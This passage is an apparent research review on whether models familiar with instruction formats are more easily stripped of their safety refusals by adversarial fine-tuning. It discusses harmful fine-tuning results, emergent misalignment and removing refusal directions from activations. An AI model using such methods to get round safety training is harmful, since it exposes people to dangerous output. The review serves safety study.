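# Instruction-format familiarity and susceptibility to adversarial fine-tuning

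## Instruction formats, chat templates and adversarial fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an online interface. Most practitioners fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as building a better customer-service assistant. Adversarial fine-tuning aims to make a model behave harmfully or to stop it refusing harmful requests.

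Adversarial fine-tuning works faster on some models than others, and one proposed reason is their familiarity with the instruction format. Fine-tuning data usually consists of requests followed by responses, and language models are now trained on a good deal of text in that form before formal instruction tuning. A model that already handles the format well might need fewer examples to learn what the responses teach, including harmful behaviour.

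### From next-token prediction to refusal

Pretraining comes first. The developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, documents and code through the model and adjusts the weights to lower a single quantity, the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t. The loss is high wherever the model gave that token a low probability. The formula treats questions like any other text, so training produces a model that continues text. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a model, given "What is the capital of France?", may well continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy. In a real example from the book, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order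 and the rules on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training in answering people, wrote two sentences about George W. Bush and stopped.

Many developers now insert midtraining between those two kinds of model. This is a late phase of training on a smaller and more selective mixture of data, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training (the later stages that turn a text-continuer into an assistant), with data that often includes code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining,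 then a shorter phase on long documents. The midtraining mixture includes instruction data to prepare the model for post-training. The model produced by these three phases is called a base model because it has had no separate instruction-training stage, but it has already trained on instruction data.

Instruction training follows. The developer collects requests with good answers and continues training with the same loss, except that only the answer counts towards it. For a request q and an answer a:

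loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The model still reads the user's request but is not trained to predict it. Further stages usually follow, many using reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers instead of single tokens. An instruction-trained model has been through this process.

Post-training usually includes refusal training. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI long trained the models behind ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the apparent intent of the request. For GPT-5, the company instead used a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness. A plainly unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well. This makes the attack success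 rate, a common measure, harder to interpret. It is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, but a model trained with the newer method may answer such a request without giving any harmful information.

### One request in three layouts

To ask for the capital of France in plain text, a user could write "The capital of France is" and let the model finish the sentence. In a question-and-answer format, the prompt might be "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", and the model fills in the text after the last colon. Any base model whose training data included quizzes, school worksheets or help pages has been trained on text in a similar format.

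A chat template uses markers to show where each turn begins and ends. One marker opens the user's turn, the question follows, and two more markers close that turn and open the assistant's. The model writes "The capital of France is Paris" and then a closing marker, at which point the software stops generation. Many templates also put a system message at the top, where the developer can leave standing instructions. The markers are often control tokens, which are single entries in the model's vocabulary used only for this purpose. Lambert shows several templates that wrap identical words in different markers, and each model is trained to use a particular template.

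An instruction format is any layout that presents text as a request followed by a response, which includes both the question-and-answer version and the chat version. A chat template is a narrower term for the exact format, including role markers and control tokens, in which a particular model receives a conversation.

In small trial runs, Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo 3 team midtrained models on instruction data with and without chat control tokens. Models trained with the tokens kept emitting them at test time and scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 49.43 for models trained without them. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. When the team kept the template but wrote its markers in ordinary text, the score was 46.02, so the drop came mainly from the control tokens, which were absent from pretraining,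 and only slightly from the layout. The team removed both the template and the tokens from the midtraining data and separated requests from responses with plain line breaks.

So Olmo 3's base models had practice with instructions but, by design, none with the control tokens of a chat template. Format familiarity is how well a model already predicts and uses an instruction format before the fine-tuning under study begins. Format match is how closely the fine-tuning format resembles the format used to test the model later, regardless of the model's history. If someone fine-tuned an Olmo 3 base model on questions and answers separated by line breaks and then tested it in a chat template, familiarity would be high but the match would be poor.

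### What fine-tuning does to a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Many experimenters instead use LoRA, which keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and trains two small, thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were W + BA. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory use compared with full fine-tuning. Two experiments with the same fine-tuning data may therefore differ in how much of the model the training could change.

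*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) set off much of the research on safety under fine-tuning. The researchers studied two assistants that had been through extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses with the worst grade, which is a stricter standard than counting every failure to refuse.

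Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 50.0%. A hundred examples raised Llama-2's rate to 80.0% and made little further difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The researchers were struck that a handful of examples could undo most of the effect of safety training that had used thousands or millions of data points. They concluded that the safety training of the day had changed the models only superficially.

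Fine-tuning on harmless data also did some damage, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another harmless collection, had a somewhat smaller effect on both. Qi and colleagues suggested that the new training may overwrite the model's safety training, or that practice at being helpful may make the model less likely to refuse.

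These results are weak evidence about the effect of layout, because the researchers used one conversational structure for all the training data and both models were already instruction-trained. The problem has also persisted beyond the models of 2023. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) raised the worst-case StrongREJECT scores of all 21 open models they tested above 0.74. StrongREJECT rates how compliant, specific and convincing an answer to a harmful request is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

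Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure computer code or risky financial advice, can also cause broad harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. For example, the model may give a disturbing reply to "I am bored". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some test questions drew much worse answers than others, and that in most of their runs the effect grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. This is consistent with the idea that a model which learns such data more readily also becomes misaligned more readily, though a falling loss has many causes besides a familiar format.

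Some researchers have studied how models represent refusal internally. As a model reads a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests defines a refusal direction. Strengthening the activations along this direction makes the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and removing their component along it makes the model refuse fewer. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two small models, but even five did not reliably control refusals in general, such as those of a model instructed to decline everything. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests and found a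 distinct direction for each, with the safety-related directions closer to one another than to the rest.

If safety refusals depend on so little internal structure, it is less surprising that a few examples can disrupt them. Refusals may also be linked to format. In one of their models, Joad and colleagues measured activity at the chat-template token just before the response begins, on the assumption that whether the model will comply is already determined by then. Their experiments were not designed to show whether the template itself helps trigger refusals.

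### Three measures of susceptibility

Susceptibility means how readily fine-tuning makes a model harmful. A study can measure it by how fast harmfulness increases, how much it increases, or the level it finally reaches. Invented figures for two models show why the choice matters. A step here is one update of the weights.

| Attack success rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 2% |
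| After 10 steps | 70% | 12% |
| After 100 steps | 90% | 82% |
| Speed: rise in the first 10 steps | 30 points | 10 points |
| Change from the starting level | 50 points | 80 points |
| Final level | 90% | 82% |

Model A could be a base model that never had refusal training, and Model B an instruction-trained model that did. A is more susceptible by speed and final level, while B is more susceptible by change from the start. A researcher could also call B faster because its rate rose sixfold in ten steps, while A's did not double. All of these descriptions are accurate, but comparing only final levels would hide that A had much less refusal to lose.

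A model whose harmfulness rises faster during fine-tuning can also end up with a lower harmfulness rate. In a second adversarial test, Qi and colleagues trained the same two assistants on only ten conversations and varied the number of passes over them. Both models began with a harmfulness rate of 0%. After three passes, Llama-2 had reached 54.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 7.3%. After ten passes, the order had reversed, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 87.3% and Llama-2 at 68.2%, slightly below the 72.1% it had reached after five. The early gap should be interpreted cautiously, because OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes, and each pass may have trained GPT-3.5 Turbo much less aggressively than Llama-2.

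### The hypothesis and its rivals

The weak form of the familiarity hypothesis is that a model which already handles an instruction format well learns any new instructed behaviour faster, including harmful behaviour. Such a model should also be quicker to learn to answer in rhyme or sort customer complaints, and it might learn refusals faster too, since refusal training also uses requests and responses. On this view, a model less familiar with the format might become just as harmful after longer training.

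Under the strong form, familiarity itself makes a model more vulnerable. Suppose two models had the same abilities and refusal training, and were fine-tuned on the same harmful data with the same settings, but one had seen far more instruction-formatted text in pretraining. If the strong form is true, that model would become more harmful, and the gap would persist after both had trained long enough to level off. Evidence for the weak form does not establish this, and neither does a simple comparison of older and newer models, because developers who add instruction data to pretraining tend to change much else at the same time.

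One rival explanation is that fine-tuning does the most harm when its format resembles the one in which people later use or test the model, regardless of how well the model knew that format beforehand. The other is that the harm depends mainly on what the responses teach, how many there are and how far training moves the weights, with format a minor influence.

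## How much instruction text base models have already seen

One way to test the familiarity hypothesis is to fine-tune a base model and an instruction-trained model on the same harmful data and see which changes faster. This requires a base model that is unfamiliar with instructions, but most recent base models have already seen some. Arcee AI wrote in its announcement of *Trinity Large*, an open model with 400 billion parameters, that "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." By testing a model, experimenters can partly measure how much instruction data it has absorbed, but they also need information from its developer.

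### Measuring familiarity

The most direct measure is prediction loss. An experimenter takes a fixed set of questions and answers, wraps the questions in a layout f, and computes the model's average loss on the n tokens of each answer:

answer loss in layout f = −(1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | f(q), a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A low loss may only mean that the model is strong or the answers are easy, so the useful number is the difference in loss between layouts within one model. Suppose, for example, that the loss per token is 1.1 when the question sits between "Question:" and "Answer:", and 1.9 when the same question sits in a chat template, a difference of 0.8. The experimenter can also measure the loss on the layout's own tokens, to see how much probability the model gives to the marker that closes a turn at the end of an answer.

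That last figure is bound to be bad for some models. A model represents each input token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts whenever the token appears. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes setting the embeddings of the Laguna models' chat tokens at random before pretraining and leaving them unchanged until midtraining, so until then they held no learned information. In the larger of the two models, introducing the tokens caused spikes in the weight updates and other instabilities. The team fixed these by starting each new token's embedding at the average of the embeddings for the word fragments in its name and giving the token a short warm-up.

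Another measure is the answering rate, the share of questions that a model answers instead of continuing the text with, for example, more questions. The third is accuracy with and without a template. If adding a template lowers the score, the model presumably handles that template badly. Both measures are easier to interpret than a loss, but both are affected by more than familiarity. A model can be familiar with a format and still not answer by default, and its accuracy also depends on its knowledge of the subject.

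### Qwen2.5 and the missing template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, applied the second and third measures to six base models. They wanted to know what the models could already do, so that they could work out what reinforcement learning adds. They presented 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, in three ways: without a template, in the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, and in Qwen's own chat template, including its control tokens. The R1-Zero template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in plain text, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response tried to answer the question, well or badly, or only continued the text.

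The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate on questions without a template, and Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered less often with the R1 template, and they answered 100% of the questions without any template.

The team next tested two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks. These are the scores, in percent, for the larger one, with 7 billion parameters:

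| Prompt | Average of five benchmarks | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8 | 61.6 | 10.7 |
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen chat template | 26.5 | 50.6 | 9.9 |
| Question alone | 38.2 | 69.0 | 21.3 |

The traditional way to get answers from a base model is to give it four worked examples, but using the bare question gave a score about 60% higher. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored highest with the bare question, at 33.1, compared with 24.2 with the chat template and 19.7 with the worked examples.

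Qwen's developers disclosed that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining used question-answer pairs from a chat model. Liu and colleagues inferred that each answer directly followed its question in the training text, and that the model trained to predict both. Such a model would continue a bare question with an answer, as in its training text. They warned that these base models may already resemble instruction-trained ones when prompted without a template.

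If they are right, familiarity is specific to a particular layout. Qwen2.5-Math-7B would do well with one instruction format and badly with another that most readers would consider clearer. The score of zero with the R1 template is so extreme that it may partly reflect the template disrupting the form of the answer, as the control tokens did in the Olmo 3 trials, rather than a loss of mathematical skill.

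A few months later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation for Qwen2.5's scores. They truncated benchmark problems and asked models to complete them. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and it answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, both models' completion rates were 0%, and Qwen's accuracy on the truncated problems fell to 2%. Qwen2.5 had evidently trained on MATH-500 and memorised much of it.

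If Qwen2.5 learned a format, the bare question should work best on any problem, including new ones, and the model should answer by default on subjects other than mathematics. If it memorised benchmarks, the advantage should shrink or disappear on problems that never leaked. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed only one of the 272 truncated Minerva Math problems (0.37%). Yet in the table above, dropping the chat template more than doubled the score on that benchmark. Memorised wording cannot easily account for that, though the model may have seen reworded versions, and the gain for the smaller model was slight (15.1 against 12.5).

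The explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues suspect that the leak came partly from GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions, and a problem followed by its solution is itself joined question-and-answer text. Format can even determine whether a leak raises a benchmark score. Ettinger and colleagues found that all of GSM8K had leaked into the Olmo 3 midtraining data, and removing the leaked problems improved the GSM8K score. Marin's developers had attributed a similar result in their own open model to the leaked copies being laid out differently from the test.

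Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning could raise Qwen2.5's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated this on MATH-500 and found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to its chat template, which brought its accuracy with the template up to what it already was without one. In any of the fine-tuning experiments discussed later, a curve that rises quickly may likewise reflect the model getting used to a layout, as well as anything it learns from the content.

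It is uncertain whether later Qwen base models know the chat template itself. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B "already uses the correct chat template, even as a base model", while Llama 3.1 8B did not follow the template until the experimenters also trained its output layer. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given the same kind of prompt. A model's family is not a reliable guide to how familiar a base model is with a template, so experimenters have to test the exact model.

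### Base models that refuse

Some base models also refuse harmful requests. In 2024, researchers gave 100 such requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models and their chat versions, and counted the responses that opened with a typical refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's original LLaMA 7B. On average they refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions.

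In Qwen and Gemma, many of the base models' refusals read like a chatbot's. Removing the refusal direction from the base models' activations nearly eliminated their refusals, and it made little difference whether the researchers computed the direction from the base model or from its chat version. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

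LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests, even though Meta had trained it on text from before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, and often cited ignorance or inability. Removing the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. A later check used Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data, the Pile, is public. Pythia refused 13% of requests when the prompt only labelled the request as coming from a user and the reply as coming from an assistant. It refused every request when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, though many of those replies again cited ignorance or inability.

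People who discussed these results disagreed about the cause. One possibility is that models trained on web pages from after late 2022 have seen many polite refusals, because ChatGPT transcripts had become common online. Another is that developers added instruction data deliberately. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to improve instruction-following, and says that previous Qwen models had it too. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, which would leave fewer examples of anyone complying with a harmful request. A base model trained on enough fiction and correspondence may also predict that an assistant asked to do something terrible will decline. One participant thought such a model would be less likely to predict a refusal from a "henchman".

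LLaMA 1 and Pythia both refused requests despite having no known chatbot transcripts or special instruction data in their training, which suggests that neither is necessary for refusal. The newer models' smoother refusals are consistent with training on chatbot text or instruction data, but comparing three models that differ in size, age and data cannot show which of the two is responsible. Counting opening phrases also does not distinguish refusing on principle from failing to understand the request. For later comparisons, it matters that a base model's attack success rate before fine-tuning may be well below 100% and can change substantially with the prompt.

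### Training on answers without questions

The answering rate captures what a model does by default, which may be a poor guide to what it is able to do. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, designed a method called Response Tuning to find out how much of instruction-following is present before instruction training. It keeps the loss of ordinary instruction training but deletes the request, so the model sees only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an answer:

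loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

This formula contains no request, so the model cannot learn from it that an answer should fit the request. At test time, the researchers restored the request with its usual marker and examined the model's output.

In Response Tuning, researchers trained four base models on only the answers from three instruction collections: Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA, which has just 1,000 examples. Human raters judged the models' responses to 805 test requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, they rated 95% of the untuned base model's responses unacceptable. They rated 79% to 91% of responses excellent after Response Tuning, depending on the collection, compared with 91% to 97% after normal instruction training. In side-by-side comparisons of the two kinds of trained Llama model, raters declared a tie about four times in five. They preferred the normally trained model in most of the remaining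 comparisons, often because its answer had a more suitable form.

Training on responses alone also taught models to refuse. The researchers mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals, each explaining the policy behind it, into 1,000 ordinary answers, and again left out the requests. The resulting models refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on the pairs, although they needed more examples. Because this training never paired an unsafe request with a refusal, the models' ability to match requests to the stated policies must have come from earlier training.

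In another trial, An and colleagues had GPT-4o make 1,000 passages from news articles more readable and adjust their tone, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten passages. Although this training text was not made up of answers, the model could still respond sensibly to a range of requests, in a rather clipped style.

An and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these base models had secretly trained on chat data. The first, that the untuned models could hardly answer anything, is the weaker, because a modest amount of chat data early in pretraining might leave an ability that does not show by default. The second is that the main result held when they repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, an early open model whose developers confirmed that its pretraining data contained no text in the chat template used. OLMo-7B had certainly read ordinary questions and answers, though, and An and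 colleagues suggest that a model might pick up the pattern from discussion threads on Stack Exchange.

Base models seem to learn a good deal about how requests relate to responses from web text alone, and fine-tuning can bring that out by changing what the responses look like. A model with an answering rate near zero may therefore be more familiar with instructions than that rate suggests, and may need only a little fine-tuning to start answering. Removing deliberate instruction data from pretraining would not remove the familiarity that comes from forums and school worksheets.

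### What developers have disclosed

Developers also add instruction data deliberately, and since 2025 several developers of open models have published figures for it. The fullest account is for Olmo 3. Of its 100 billion midtraining tokens, 1.1% came from the instruction data of an earlier model, Tülu 3, and 5.0% from Flan, an older collection of tasks rewritten as instructions. Another 13.9% was synthetic questions and answers, and about 8.3% was worked reasoning for models that think before answering. These sources total about 28 billion tokens, which is about half a percent of the model's training data but is concentrated near the end of training.

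The team added the instruction and reasoning data to improve ordinary performance. In a trial at the same token budget, midtraining with the data gave an average score of 50.7 on the team's tests of base models, against 48.8 without it, and every category improved. A second incentive for developers is that the model may need less instruction training afterwards. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which about 1% of instruction data reduced that need substantially.

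Other developers start adding instruction data much earlier than midtraining. In *K2-V2* (2025), the pretraining data includes roughly 950 billion words of question-answer pairs that a small instruction-trained model wrote from existing documents. For the Korean model in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the share of questions and answers fell from 13.04% in the first stage of pretraining to 8.95% in the second and 5.38% in the third. The training data for its successor, described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), has a separate category for data in the format of supervised fine-tuning (instruction training on example answers). The small models in *FineInstructions* (2026) were pretrained entirely on instructions and answers.

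NVIDIA has probably done the most to spread the practice. It pretrained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) partly on synthetic data in the style of supervised fine-tuning, on general subjects, science and code. For Ultra, it added large sets of multiple-choice and open-ended questions modelled on benchmarks. In a 100-billion-token trial, these questions raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9.

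NVIDIA also publishes much of this data, and other developers reuse it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on every released part of the Nemotron collection, including the instruction-style set. The collection supplied about 70% of the model's 12.5-trillion-token corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also draws on the collection. Instruction-style mixtures of mathematics, code and general requests made up 1.57 trillion, or nearly 7%, of the roughly 23 trillion tokens prepared for its main phase of pretraining. Two base models from different companies may therefore have been trained on the same instructions, so an experimenter who compares them should not assume that their training data is independent.

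Base models differ more in their exposure to chat tokens than in their exposure to instruction data. The Olmo 3 team kept chat tokens out of midtraining, whereas the Laguna team introduced them there to format multi-turn conversations. A Laguna "base model" saved after midtraining would therefore have been trained on its chat tokens, unlike one saved just before.

One option for researchers who want a model that hasn't seen instruction data is TrueBase, an early version of Trinity Large that Arcee AI released after 10 trillion tokens of training. Arcee also released the base model from the end of the same run, at 17 trillion tokens. Comparing the two is useful but doesn't isolate the effect of instruction data, because the later model also had 7 trillion more tokens of training and a different learning-rate schedule.

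Disclosure is least complete for Qwen, which many experimenters use. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes trillions of synthetic tokens in formats that include textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code, but does not give a total for each format. djstrong, a user of a public leaderboard, had already pointed out in *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?* that a Qwen base model given a short phrase might go on to write exercises and then a dialogue between a human and an assistant. Another user noted that Qwen base models scored about 40 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, when a base model should score about 15 or less. The leaderboard's maintainers asked Qwen's developers for an explanation, but the discussion closed without a recorded reply.

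Even when the percentage of instruction data is published, an experimenter trying to predict how familiar a model is with a format would also want to know the data's exact layout, when in training it appeared, how often the model saw it and how much of it consisted of refusals. Stated percentages can also be wrong. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports that the developers of VectraYX-600M, a small Spanish-language model for computer security, set instruction data at 10% of its pretraining mixture, but when they counted the tokens the model had actually read, the share was about 0.1%.

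## The case that format familiarity speeds harmful learning

Under the familiarity hypothesis, a model unfamiliar with the instruction format must learn two things from harmful question-and-answer pairs: to respond to a request with an answer, and to comply when the request is harmful. A model familiar with the format already answers requests, so the same data mainly teach it to comply, and it should need fewer examples.

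The argument has three steps. First, a model familiar with the instruction format already assigns high probability to the layout of the training examples, so little of the loss comes from layout. Second, because the model has little left to learn about layout, training mostly changes the kind of answer it gives. Third, this holds for any kind of answer, including harmful ones. The first step is true almost by definition, and experiments with harmless data partly support the second. The third is largely an extrapolation.

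### Splitting the loss

Let F stand for the format of a response a: whether it answers the request at all, stays in the assistant's turn and stops where it should. Every response has exactly one format, so the rules of probability split its loss into two parts with nothing left over:

−log p(a | q) = −log p(F | q) − log p(a | q, F)

The first part is the loss on the format, and the second is the loss on the content given that format. The content part splits again if K stands for the kind of answer, such as complying or refusing:

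−log p(a | q, F) = −log p(K | q, F) − log p(a | q, F, K)

The final term covers the wording and the facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model unfamiliar with the format answers in it with probability p = 0.30, and a familiar model does so with p = 0.96. Their format losses are 1.20 and 0.04. If a single adjustable number, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), controls the choice between answering and not answering, each training example raises it in proportion to 1 − p. That factor is 0.70 for the unfamiliar model and 0.04 for the familiar one, which has almost nothing left to learn about format.

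This does not yet show that the familiar model learns the content faster. The two parts of the loss add up, and so do their gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights), so a large push on format takes nothing away from the push on content. The hypothesis needs some further reason, and there are at least three candidates:

- A harmful answer requires both parts. Its probability is p(F | q) × p(K | q, F), so a model could learn to comply and still score low because it seldom answers. An experimenter can remove this effect by counting only the responses that are answers.
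- Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update, so a larger gradient does not produce a proportionally larger step. Format and content then compete for a step of limited size.
- A model that already represents text as a request and a response may have internal features that the new behaviour can build on.

The second and third would be real differences in learning speed, but either could be brief. In a 200-token answer, a format loss of 1.20 is very small compared with the loss on the words, and the Response Tuning experiments suggest that base models need little training to start answering.

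### How fast familiar models learn harmless tasks

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured speed most directly in *Instruction Pre-Training*. They pretrained two 500-million-parameter models from scratch on the same number of tokens. They used ordinary web text for one model, and for the other they supplemented a fifth of the documents with instruction-response pairs that a separate model had written about them, about 200 million pairs in all. They then gave both models the same instruction training and tracked their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

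Before instruction training, the models scored 25.4 and 25.3, about what guessing would achieve with four options. During it, the model pretrained with instructions quickly pulled ahead. Cheng and colleagues inferred that it learned faster because the tasks in the two stages were similar. The nearly equal starting scores rule out a simple head start on the test, but models that score at the level of guessing can still differ in knowledge. The instruction-pretrained model was already ahead on several other benchmarks, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (62.0 against 57.5). The added pairs were also comprehension exercises, so they changed what the model practised as well as the format.

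*The Flan Collection* (2023) reports a similar pattern for T5, an older Google model. The researchers compared plain T5 with Flan-T5, a version that had already had instruction training on a very large set of tasks. They fine-tuned both models separately on each of five tasks left out of that training. Flan-T5 learned much faster on all five and reached higher peak accuracy. But training on so many tasks teaches a model much besides the format of instructions, so format familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

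*Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (Gupta, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) includes a control that helps with this problem. It compares Tk-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained with instructions on 757 tasks, with the same T5 trained on the same tasks using only bare inputs and outputs. Both models then learned 119 new tasks from about 6% of the available data. When trained on all the new tasks together, Tk-Instruct scored 70.40 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and the control scored 65.63. With half as much data, Tk-Instruct scored 66.78, still above the control's score with the full amount.

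Tk-Instruct needed less than half the data to match the control, but some of that gain may have come from extra information in its prompts. For the new tasks, these contained a written definition and two worked examples, which made the average training input about four times as long. The control received no instructions in the second stage either. The gain was also uneven. When each task had its own model, Tk-Instruct's best score for judging whether a question is answerable was 75.15, against 80.36 for plain T5.

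All three studies found that the more familiar model learned faster, and in all three it had some other advantage as well.

### Studies of final performance

A larger group of studies compared models only at the end of training. *FineInstructions* turned web documents into instruction-answer pairs, using about 18 million templates drawn from real users' queries. It pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on either the documents or the pairs, with the same number of tokens. Training on the pairs instead of the documents raised accuracy on MixEval, a blend of academic benchmarks, from 17.8% to 31.7% with a 23-billion-token corpus, and from 24.0% to 33.0% with a 300-billion-token one.

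The researchers did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so these figures show that a model pretrained on pairs answers better, but not whether it would learn a new behaviour faster. The test may also have favoured the models pretrained on pairs, because the documents-only models had to answer in an "Instruction:" and "Answer:" template they had not trained on, though the researchers read the responses and found few that were badly malformed.

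Format alone also seems unlikely to explain the gain. A third model, trained on 300 billion tokens of a different set of synthetic questions and answers, scored only 27.1% on MixEval. In head-to-head comparisons on open-ended requests, a judge model preferred the FineInstructions model to this third model 76.1% of the time, but to the documents-only model only 63.6%. The researchers credit the variety of their instructions. The questions in the weaker set often made sense only alongside the source document, so the two models got quite different practice.

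*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, mixed in one of five other sources partway through (midtraining), and then fine-tuned them on four datasets. It measured how close two datasets were by comparing how often individual tokens appear in each. The closer the midtraining data was to the fine-tuning data, relative to ordinary web text, the more it tended to lower the loss after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest model. For the largest model, adding code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on code from 2.174 to 1.888, and adding mathematics lowered the loss on grade-school problems from 0.942 to 0.851.

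The instruction-formatted source, Flan, made almost no difference. Even after fine-tuning on the LIMA instructions, the loss was 3.316 both with and without Flan. Flan made up only 5% of its mixture, so this is not a strong test, but the large gains in this study came from matching the subject matter. The main comparisons also used final loss, and two models can reach the same final loss at very different speeds.

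The same work includes a theoretical bound with an awkward implication for the familiarity hypothesis. Call the loss on pretraining text the old loss and the loss on fine-tuning data the new loss. With learning rate η and a constant L for how sharply the old loss curves:

rise in old loss ≤ −η Σ (∇old · ∇new) + L η (starting new loss − best possible new loss)

The sum runs over the training steps and lowers the bound when the two gradients point the same way. The last term is smaller for a model that starts closer to the new data, because it has less to learn, so such a model should forget less. In the experiments, models that did better on the new data also tended to keep more of their performance on web text (a correlation of 0.64). The experiments did not measure refusals. But if fine-tuning erodes refusals as it erodes other earlier learning, a model familiar with the format should lose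 fewer of them during benign fine-tuning, even if it learns harmful answers faster when trained on them.

The weak form of the hypothesis also predicts that a less familiar model can catch up with more training, but this did not happen in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, and for some of the models a fifth of the data was reasoning problems in a question-and-answer format. Doubling the later fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without those problems raised its average score from 26.62 to 34.01. The models pretrained with them scored between 37.33 and 50.95 without the extra fine-tuning data. A gap that large and lasting probably reflects skill at reasoning, which the models learned from the early data along with the format.

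### From harmless tasks to harmful ones

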